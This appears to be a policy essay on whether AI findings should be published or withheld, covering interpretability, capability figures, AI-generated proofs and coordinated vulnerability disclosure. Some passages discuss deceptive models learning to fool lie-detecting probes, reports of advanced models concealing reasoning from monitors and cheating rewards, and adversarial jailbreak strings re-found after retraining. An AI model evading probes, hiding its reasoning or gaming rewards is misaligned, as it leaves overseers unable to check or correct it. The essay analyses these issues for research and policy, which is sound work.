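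Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that analysis has improved models many times. Besides H3, he mentions two researchers who in 2013 used a new way of analysing image classifiers to find a better one. He also cites the way Transformers represent word order as evidence against the bitter lesson. Researchers found limits in the early method and, by studying what models had learned, devised others that helped models handle much longer texts. Adding computing power to the early method would not have been enough.

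Potts doesn't quantify these gains or estimate how long they would have taken without the analysis. He also counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability. By that definition, he is probably right that interpretability lies behind every major innovation, but a policy of withholding interpretability findings would then cover much of AI research. His examples support restricting a few influential results more than they support restricting the whole field.

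He is less positive about safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find or fix the problem. If interpretability has already made models stronger but hardly any safer, it does badly by Hobbhahn and Chan's standard. Supporters can reply that the tools are still too crude to do much for either strength or safety. That may be true, but it doesn't show which benefit will grow faster as the tools improve.

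### Why many researchers favour publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan themselves made a strong case for openness. They expected that making AI safe would take many people who could build on one another's work. A researcher who plans to publish also has a reason to make sure her results hold up. Outside criticism is especially useful in interpretability, because a researcher can easily come up with a plausible but wrong explanation of what some part of a network does.

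Newcomers would lose most from secrecy. Established researchers can send one another private drafts, but a student in a city with no AI laboratory may never learn that the drafts exist. Academics also need publications to get jobs, so a field where they can't publish will attract fewer of them. Some of those who stay away would instead publish work that strengthens models more directly.

A reader replying to *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* pointed out that interpretability researchers make tools as well as discoveries, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them and complain about them. Secrecy would prevent most progress if that progress depends on software every AI developer uses, though a small group might lose little by keeping an insight secret if that one insight were enough. He would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if developers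 could then easily look inside their models and did so.

Soares could agree with much of this, since he too wanted the field to grow, but he disagreed about what to do after a major success. By then interpretability might be a large academic field whose members had built their careers on publishing, and they would be harder to persuade to stop than the few people who worked on it in 2023. Withholding findings early would avoid that problem, but it would slow the field while its findings are still mostly harmless.

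### Training a model on its own insides

By 2026 safety researchers were arguing about a different use of interpretability, in which a model's internal activity is used to train it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had invested in methods for doing this. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defended such research against people who call it "the most forbidden technique". Its writer, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, pointed out that several AI safety groups had worked on it too.

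A developer could use a probe, a small program that detects some feature of a model's internal activity, to train the model to avoid whatever the probe associates with lying. The developer could also suppress an unwanted concept inside the model during training. These methods might help where good behaviour is hard to specify from the model's outputs alone. For instance, a model may give an honest answer only because it has detected that it is being tested, and its internal activity might reveal this.

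Critics want to reserve interpretability for checking a model after training. Suppose Ines builds a probe for lying that passes 90 per cent of honest models and 10 per cent of deceptive ones. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is honest by 9. But suppose a developer trains a model until it passes. A deceptive model that had learned to hide its lies from this probe would then pass as surely as an honest one, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The training may have made the model honest, but Ines would need another test to find out.

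Defenders reply that if one kind of probe fails, a different kind may still work, or researchers may be able to train a new one on the finished model. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also argues that a model will usually change in whatever way is easiest, so if it can do well by becoming honest, it may never need to learn how to fool the probe. The piece expresses more concern about repeatedly retraining the probe during training, because the model would then have to keep escaping detection and might end up in a state where no probe works. It also doubts that critics have much to protect yet, because it considers no existing lie detector trustworthy.

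A critic replied that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. When developers train a model on its behaviour, they can still check its written reasoning and then its internal activity. If they also train on the internal activity, they may have no way left to check the model. The critic expected companies to use any method that seemed to work unless someone had already shown that it teaches models to hide things.

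The two sides disagreed about how soon this might matter. The DeepMind researcher thought leading companies would find such methods a "massive pain" to add to their training systems. Another participant said he could do it in a few days at most, and the DeepMind researcher conceded that the simplest version would be only fairly annoying. They also disagreed about Goodfire's plans. One critic believed Goodfire intended to sell these methods to leading AI companies, and couldn't see how else its investors expected to make more than a billion dollars. The DeepMind researcher had talked to the company and was fairly sure this was not its main plan.

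Outsiders can see only part of what the large companies do with interpretability. Anthropic has recently begun to mention it in system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, though the DeepMind researcher regards these uses as experimental. Researchers at large companies have also published work on training with a model's internal activity. But when a company finds a useful trick and keeps it secret, there is no public trace, so outsiders can't tell from published work whether companies hold back a little or a lot.

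### Which worry is a reason to withhold

People who warn against interpretability research often combine two fears, that a finding will speed up AI development and that training on a measurement will make it unreliable as a check. Either could be true without the other. H3 made state space models better at language without making any test less reliable. A developer could also ruin a lie detector by training a model on it, without making the model more capable.

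The only reason to withhold the finding itself is concern that it would speed up AI development, and that reason holds only if secrecy would work. AI developers must be unlikely to make the discovery soon on their own, and the finding must save them more time than it saves safety researchers. Trusted safety researchers should also be able to use it privately, because otherwise secrecy would delay them too. A new explanation of how Transformers learn might meet these conditions, but another example of a known mechanism almost certainly would not.

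Training on a measurement might spoil it as a check, so developers have a reason to keep some measurements out of training. Withholding research wouldn't ensure that they do, because a company with its own models and engineers can build a probe without reading anyone's paper. The DeepMind researcher expected leading companies to work out such methods themselves if they wanted them enough. Withholding the research could even do harm. If companies assume that a method is safe until someone proves otherwise, a published experiment in which a model learned to fool its probe might stop them.

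The case for keeping the probe itself secret is better. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested holding some safety tests in reserve so that developers can't train on them. Ines could publish how her probe works and how often it fails without giving the developer the probe or the examples she used to build it. This would only partly protect her test, because a model that has learned to evade the developer's own probes may also evade hers.

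## Findings about what AI can do and how to improve it

Capability findings include measurements of what a system can do and methods for building or improving one. Fu and colleagues published both kinds when they reported that H3 solved a puzzle that older designs had failed and explained how to build it.

Suppose a company discovers how to train a model with a third of the usual computation. If it publishes the method, any rival that can follow the paper can make the same saving, including some that previously had too few computers to train such a model. If it publishes only the model's exam scores, rivals learn that they are behind but still have to work out how to catch up.

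Measurements are also more useful than methods to everyone else. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it gives wrong advice, and a bank needs to know whether thieves can use it to break into accounts. Neither could do much with a training recipe. Withholding a method therefore tends to prevent more harm each month (a larger h in the earlier formula for the value of secrecy) and to deprive defenders of less (a smaller d), so the case for secrecy is stronger for methods.

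Findings about what an AI can do can be hard to separate from findings about how to improve it. Suppose Ines wants to know whether a chatbot can write convincing scam emails. It succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts when she simply asks, and in 60 of 100 after she has spent a month rewording her instructions. The higher figure is the better measurement, because scammers will reword their instructions too. But her instructions are also a method for getting better scam emails from the chatbot. Readers have to trust her figure if she leaves them out, but publishing them would let scammers skip the month's work.

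### When news of success is enough

A measurement can help a rival even if it contains no method, because it shows that something is possible. Suppose an attempt on a hard problem costs C, success is worth V, and a company thinks it has a probability p of succeeding. The attempt is worth making when

p × V > C, or p > C / V

If an attempt costs $15 million and success would be worth $50 million, a company needs at least a 30 per cent chance of success to break even. A company that puts its chance at 10 per cent will not try. If it then hears that a rival's model has succeeded, it may raise its estimate to 50 per cent and go ahead.

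OpenAI seems to have reacted to news of this kind in 2026. In September it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI said it spent millions of dollars applying its model to these problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

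The case may not be a pure example, because OpenAI may have had part of the method as well as the news that a solution was close. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI had heard rival researchers were close to a solution. The rivals were Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been using both companies' AI tools. Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route as theirs, and some people accused the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing.

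The inequality also shows when a measurement gives rivals little help. A score slightly better than last month's will hardly change anyone's estimate of p, and a company that was already confident would have tried anyway. News of a first success matters most to people who doubted it was possible and can afford to try.

Attackers seldom have the money to build a leading model, so a finding about what a model can do helps them mainly if they can use that model. If a researcher reports that a public chatbot can find flaws in banking software, a thief can use the same chatbot to look for them. The thief learns much less if only the developer can use the model, and banks still get a warning before anything similar goes on sale.

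### GPT-2 and MIRI

In February 2019, OpenAI published most of its findings about GPT-2 but withheld the full model. It described the model's design, reported its test scores and printed samples of its writing. It released a small version with 124 million parameters, but not the full version with 1.5 billion, the training data or the code. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and fake reviews, impersonate others online and automate spam. It also called the decision an experiment, meant to start a discussion about how to publish such work before models became more dangerous.

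Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others complained that academics could neither check its claims nor study the model's faults. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and worked with outside researchers on how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it generated. It released the full model in November, saying it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

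The lack of evidence for misuse could mean that the delay in releasing GPT-2 gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. Nobody can tell which from one case. Either way, the delay did not keep the method secret. GPT-2 showed that a known design became much more capable when its builders enlarged it and trained it on more text, and any company with enough computers could act on that finding.

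OpenAI later reversed the arrangement, letting the public use a model while withholding how it was made. It sold access to GPT-4 in March 2023 and published the model's exam scores, but gave no details of its size, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

MIRI had adopted a stricter policy in November 2018, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Nate Soares wrote that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. He thought that researchers trying to understand the foundations of intelligence might discover ways to build stronger systems. He also expected them to think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share.

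MIRI's researchers withheld results unless they had a reason to publish, which is the reverse of what most researchers do. That policy is easier to defend for an organisation looking for methods than for a company with millions of users, who need to know what its products can do. At the end of 2020 Soares judged that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, but it meant that few outsiders could point out mistakes at the time or learn from them afterwards.

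### Pachocki's figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a set of measurements that AI companies usually keep secret. They appeared in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and they track pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large collection of text. His measure is log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity that Fu and colleagues used. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

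L = −(1/N) × [ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_N]

where P₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, P₂ to the second, and so on. Lower is better. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, L would be 0.69.

Pachocki tested the models on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Lower scores are better on this test. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model scored about 0.76 and began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the right token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. He expects further surprising abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

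He published the figures because he wants AI companies to agree on common limits. They would promise not to pass a certain level until they could better understand and monitor their models, for instance by finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

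Competitors learned from the essay that a score of 0.76 is attainable and that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics around that score, so a company whose model scores 0.80 has more reason to pay for the next improvement. They didn't learn how to make that improvement. Pachocki attributed OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but did not describe the research. The figures would have been of little use for his purpose if he had kept them secret, because companies can hardly agree on a limit if each one hides how close it is.

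Other companies could follow his example. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi says that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested one of its own models on the same code and reported a score of 0.819. He called on Anthropic to publish too, but acknowledged that the law on share sales might prevent it until mid-December. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin argued that such figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. But a company that is ahead may lose less by revealing its position than one that is behind, so OpenAI's willingness is only weak evidence that the figures aren't sensitive for its rivals.

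The figures could also mislead a government that relied on them. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which taught models to reason step by step. A limit on log-perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Pachocki concedes that his measure leaves out such reasoning, and he proposes limits that also use other measurements. Outsiders can't confirm the figures, because they don't have the models or, in most cases, the code that OpenAI tests them on.

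### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematicians can judge a proof without access to the system that found it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, each of which may include several proofs or consequences of the same discovery. The claimed results include a solution to a geometry problem called the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis.

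Readers found mistakes almost at once. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results had been translated into Lean by then. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi writes that the withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results it had not translated could have problems.

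Human readers have to judge the rest, and some of the papers are very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Publishing a proof lets others check it, but that may take years.

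Before the release, OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that this group confirmed the results. But Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its involvement was not a validation and that other mathematicians must still examine the work. By October, some of the results had passed a formal check, but many still needed a careful reading.

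Checkers got much further with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced on 20 November. The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its mathematics library, certified it within a day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, which addressed the worry that his files might prove an easier theorem with the same name.

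They then had to check the proof itself, which is about 17 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several proof checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The volunteers also worked from an exported copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

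Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a record of his own checks, which showed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproven assumptions added. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

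There is therefore very strong evidence that the proof is correct, although nobody yet fully understands it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he doesn't follow every argument in it. None of the people who checked the proof needed access to Claude.

### What a proof leaves open about its author

Alpöge also wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end of the work. The proof can't confirm this, because the files would be just as valid if he had directed every step or if Claude had done everything alone. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude. Axios later reported that it was an unreleased one.

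OpenAI's claims about its own model raise the same problem on a larger scale. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one request to a single AI agent. Sutherland, who could check Alpöge's proof at home, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Engadget reports that OpenAI also withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem, though the advisory group had asked for both. thezvi does quote one line of the instructions, which tells the model to solve the problem even if it is "open".

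Without those records, even an honestly reported figure can mislead. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and said the average result took the equivalent of three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. That average covers only the results that OpenAI chose to publish. If the model spent three hours on every problem, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 published families of results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate either, because OpenAI left out results that it considered less significant and some of those it published may be wrong.

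A claim about what an AI system did can be false even when the mathematics is sound. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the reply of Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Bloom could refute the claim from the published literature, but to confirm that a system found a new proof unaided, someone would need to see how it did so and ideally run it again.

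Outsiders can still learn something about the models from the published proofs. If hundreds of correct solutions to old problems appear within weeks, it is hard to believe that a company's employees wrote them all by hand, so outsiders can reasonably conclude that the model is very good at mathematics. They can't tell how often it fails, how much help it had or what else it can do. Above all, they can't tell from a proof whether the model will stay within its instructions when its developer gives it access to other people's computers.

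One remedy is to let selected outsiders use the model. Business Today, in its account of the Axios report, described proposals to limit advanced systems to business, scientific and mathematical uses, and Anthropic had already restricted access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview. With such access, Sutherland could test OpenAI's claim about single requests himself. The Princeton advisers raised a more basic objection in September, when they said, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, that they did not approve of companies testing closed models on hard open problems at all.

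### Races and secrets

The usual argument for keeping methods secret is that publishing them speeds up a race between AI companies. Suppose the leading company is 12 months ahead and wants to spend six of them testing its new model. If it keeps its best training method secret, it can pause for six months and still be six months ahead. If it publishes the method and its rivals close the gap to three months, the same pause will leave it three months behind, so it may decide not to pause.

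Pachocki's forecast makes the argument more urgent. He thinks AI models could produce a rush of fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on controlling them will keep up. Better models would find better methods, which would produce better models. If each published method made research 20 per cent faster, five would make it about two and a half times as fast for every company that could use them.

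But a company that keeps its methods secret can go through the same cycle by itself. Secrecy would then slow its rivals without slowing the company, and fewer outsiders would know how fast it was moving. The company's lead would also improve safety only if the company used it to make its work safer. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, which is the kind of use that defenders of secrecy have in mind. But Axios also found employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI who feared that executives would put profit first.

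People who object to secrecy add that it concentrates knowledge in a few firms and leaves governments uninformed. Suppose a law applies to every model whose training takes more than 900 units of computation, because dangerous models used to need 1,200. A company then finds a method that cuts the requirement to 400 and keeps it secret. It can now build a dangerous model outside the law, and the government will not know that its threshold no longer covers every dangerous model. The example is invented, but one employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently.

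This objection is strongest against withholding measurements. The government needs to know that training now takes a third as much computation, and a company can report that without explaining how it achieved the reduction. If officials want to check the report, they can ask to see the method in confidence. Publishing the method would inform them too, but it would also let every company that wanted to build the same model do so with less computation.

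Outside researchers have a better case for seeing at least some of the methods. Daily Sabah, summarising the Axios report, describes two problems that worry staff at both companies. In reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. The most advanced models also reportedly conceal their reasoning or invent explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Independent researchers could help with both problems, but only if they knew roughly how the companies reward their models. A company could describe a reward that went wrong without publishing the techniques that make its training efficient.

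Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. Some thought the companies could solve these problems, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. If the report is accurate, the public learned about serious doubts about the most capable models mainly because employees talked to a journalist. Without measurements from the companies, readers can't tell how common those doubts are or what tests they are based on.

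The public can still need such measurements while a model stays inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today reports that Axios linked unreleased models to several serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. An internal model can therefore harm people who have never been able to use it. Because these people cannot notice its faults for themselves, they depend more heavily on what its developer publishes.

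## Findings about vulnerabilities

When Ines decided to wait ninety days before publishing, she was following a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The practice grew out of an old argument among computer security researchers, as a compromise between two positions. Some researchers used to publish every flaw as soon as they found it, so that users could protect themselves and the company responsible would have to act. Others told only the company and stayed silent for as long as it wanted, so that criminals wouldn't learn of the flaw before a fix existed.

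### Why there is a deadline

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store X-rays. She sends the company a private report with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. They confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a patch. After the hospitals install it, she publishes the details so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the company misses the deadline for the patch, she publishes anyway.

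Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline popular. Until November 2026, its *90+30 policy* gave companies 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it before Google published its findings. If a company released its patch on day 47, Google published on day 77. If the company had no patch by day 90, Google published that day, though it could allow two more weeks for a patch that was nearly ready. The limit fell to seven days if attackers were already using the flaw, since they already knew about it. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports between researchers and companies, also treats a company's failure to respond as a reason to publish early.

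Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that, before the deadline, Google's researchers let each company choose the date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A company that expects nobody else to find a flaw has little reason to hurry, but attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers. By July 2025, the team had recorded 2,131 flaws under its deadline and published only 95 before users had a patch, so companies were on time in about 95.5 per cent of cases. Some would have been on time anyway, but the team also found that one company's response to flaws in the same product became 40 per cent faster over seven years.

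The deadline works only if Google carries out its threat, and then criminals learn of a flaw while users are still exposed to it. Google Project Zero argued that such disclosure hardly helps attackers, because one report usually covers only part of what an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could have used another flaw. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, almost nobody would be in the Goldilocks zone. Others wanted the date to depend on the case. The Zero Day Initiative, another programme that reports flaws to companies, told eWeek that 90 days might be reasonable but "rigid inflexibility" might not, and that it would wait longer for a company working on a fix in good faith.

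### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to apply these rules to thousands of software flaws at once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company's new model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, the oldest of them 27 years old. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It described some flaws in general terms and published hash commitments, digital fingerprints of withheld documents that let readers check, once the documents are released, that they match the earlier claims.

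Anthropic also withheld the model, giving access only to about 50 organisations, mostly makers of important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. Anyone with the model could probably have found many of the same flaws again, so releasing it would have undone much of the secrecy. Anthropic promised to reveal the hidden documents no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting each flaw, but it set no date for releasing the model.

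The 90 days give maintainers time to write a patch. If they finish early, Anthropic waits about 45 days after the patch is released before publishing, because a patch protects only the users who have installed it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported progress on 22 May. In more than 1,000 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read, often with volunteer maintainers), the model had identified 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had carefully checked 1,752 of the 6,202, mostly at six outside security firms. They found that 1,587, or 90.6 per cent, were real, and that 1,094, or 62.4 per cent, were high or critical. If the rest are similar, the model had found about

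6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

serious flaws in these projects. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75. The 530 included some that nobody had checked independently, so for those the only severity rating was the model's own.

Patching had become the bottleneck because the model could find flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In an earlier project, however, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one. The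 number of patches was also low partly because many of the 90-day periods had only just begun.

A publication deadline can do harm when maintainers are overloaded. Suppose a volunteer receives ten reports on the same day and can fix two flaws a month. When a 90-day deadline passes, she will have fixed six, and attackers will be able to read about the other four. If Anthropic waits for her, it gives up the threat of publication that makes companies hurry.

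Anthropic seems to have waited past the 90-day deadline in some cases. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public list of findings about three weeks after it appeared. Ten were past the deadline, and Anthropic had not revealed them.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 97, or 6 per cent. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent. The share with a known patch had doubled, but the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these may not be real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check.

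Anthropic and the outside firms had also confirmed many flaws that they had not yet reported to maintainers, for lack of capacity. Nobody had judged that silence would do more good than harm. During the delay, an attacker could find the flaws before the maintainers heard about them.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it gave users to install a patch. It will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, and will shorten this period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others, beginning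 with flaws Anthropic reports on 1 January 2027.

Both organisations think a flaw is now much less likely to stay private for 90 days, because other people can find it with similar models. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that when the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher and the organisations that distribute the Linux operating system had agreed on five days of silence while they prepared patches. Outsiders who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

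Faster discovery by outsiders favours a shorter deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders' chance of finding a given flaw rises from 5 per cent a month to 40 per cent. The chance that the flaw stays private for three months then falls from 86 per cent (0.95³) to 22 per cent (0.6³), while the chance that it stays private for one month is still 60 per cent. A researcher who waits three months is therefore probably withholding the flaw from users when some attacker already knows about it.

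Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can already tell from a patch where the flaw was. Anand turned one published patch into a working attack in 30 minutes with a language model's help. Withholding the details after a patch is out mainly keeps them from defenders, who seldom have time to analyse patches so closely. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before publishing full technical details, so that users can install the patch first.

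Shorter deadlines could also expose more unpatched flaws. After 30 days the volunteer with ten reports would have fixed only two, and attackers could read about eight flaws instead of four. Google's older argument that publishing unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers looks weaker now, because it depends on a report taking a lot of skilled work to turn into an attack. Software companies told Google that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones. Some might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

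In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteers had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. Anthropic's 5,087 reports have led to only 629 patches, but the two organisations send very different reports. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in some programs and reports only substantial ones, with evidence of what an attacker could do. Anthropic has sent thousands of reports, including minor flaws and some that nobody had checked. Silvanovich's record suggests that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline for a modest number of good reports, but not for everything a model finds.

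To limit the burden on maintainers, Anthropic promises in its policy to agree on a pace with them before sending many reports, to include a possible patch where it can, and to consider an extra 14 days for those making progress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic is also giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that have already passed the 90-day deadline. This suggests that 90 days was too short to fix at least some of the serious flaws that would now have a 30-day deadline.

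The two organisations also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. In the earlier formula for the value of secrecy, doubling a flaw's severity doubles both h, the harm that each month of silence avoids, and d, the benefit that defenders lose. So if silence does more harm than good for a minor flaw, it will usually do even more net harm for a serious one, which supports Project Zero's view that severity doesn't determine whether to publish. But an overloaded maintainer has to choose which flaw to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws gives her a reason to start with those.

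### Who chooses the examples

Withholding details also let Anthropic choose which of the model's successes the public heard about. Ten days after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them, but not how often the model mistook sound code for a flaw. Researchers had found that similar models which detect nearly every real flaw also invent plausible ones in correct code. Schneier and Lie argued that without the rate of false alarms, nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical.

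Carlini and colleagues had already admitted that their secrecy made some claims hard to verify, and they offered the hash commitments to help hold Anthropic to account. They also reported that the search that found the 27-year-old flaw took a thousand runs, including the failed ones, and cost just under $20,000, although the successful run cost less than $50. In May Anthropic responded to the complaint more directly by reporting that reviewers had rejected 9.4 per cent of the serious-looking findings they checked. By November they had rejected 5.8 per cent of 6,376 findings of all severities.

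These rates may still flatter the model, because Anthropic sends the most serious findings for checking first and the remaining ones may be less reliable. Of the 37,966 possible flaws on the November list, 31,590 had not been through an outside firm. If only half of those were real, the share of real flaws on the whole list would be

(6,009 + 15,795) / 37,966 ≈ 57 per cent

instead of 94. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the list includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone sorted them. Anthropic could settle the question by having reviewers check a few hundred entries chosen at random. It could publish the result without describing a single flaw, so the risk of attacks is no reason to withhold it.

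Schneier and Lie also objected that one private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic can't know every specialised system, and if it overlooks a flaw in software that runs a hospital, people who had no say will suffer for it. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings inside the programme, which some of them had wanted. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that rule in May, after lawmakers and others argued that restricting the findings could disadvantage smaller organisations.

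Schneier and Lie also mention that a security company, Aisle, had repeated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. If so, withholding Mythos Preview protected users less than Anthropic implied. But Aisle knew roughly where to look from the published examples, so its success doesn't show that the smaller models would have found the flaws unaided.

### Flaws in AI models

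Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the flaw before the deadline. A software patch usually corrects the mistake that caused the problem, but Ines's two chatbots have no faulty line of code to correct. Their developers can train them to refuse her strings, but someone can then search for others that work.

Suppose Ines returns after ninety days and her strings work in none of 200 attempts. She runs her search program again, and the new strings work in 90 of 200. The developer has dealt with everything she reported, but its users are nearly as exposed as before. The delay was still useful if the developer used it to add other protections, such as watching for suspicious requests. But no deadline will make the search program safe to publish if every retrained model still has working strings to find.

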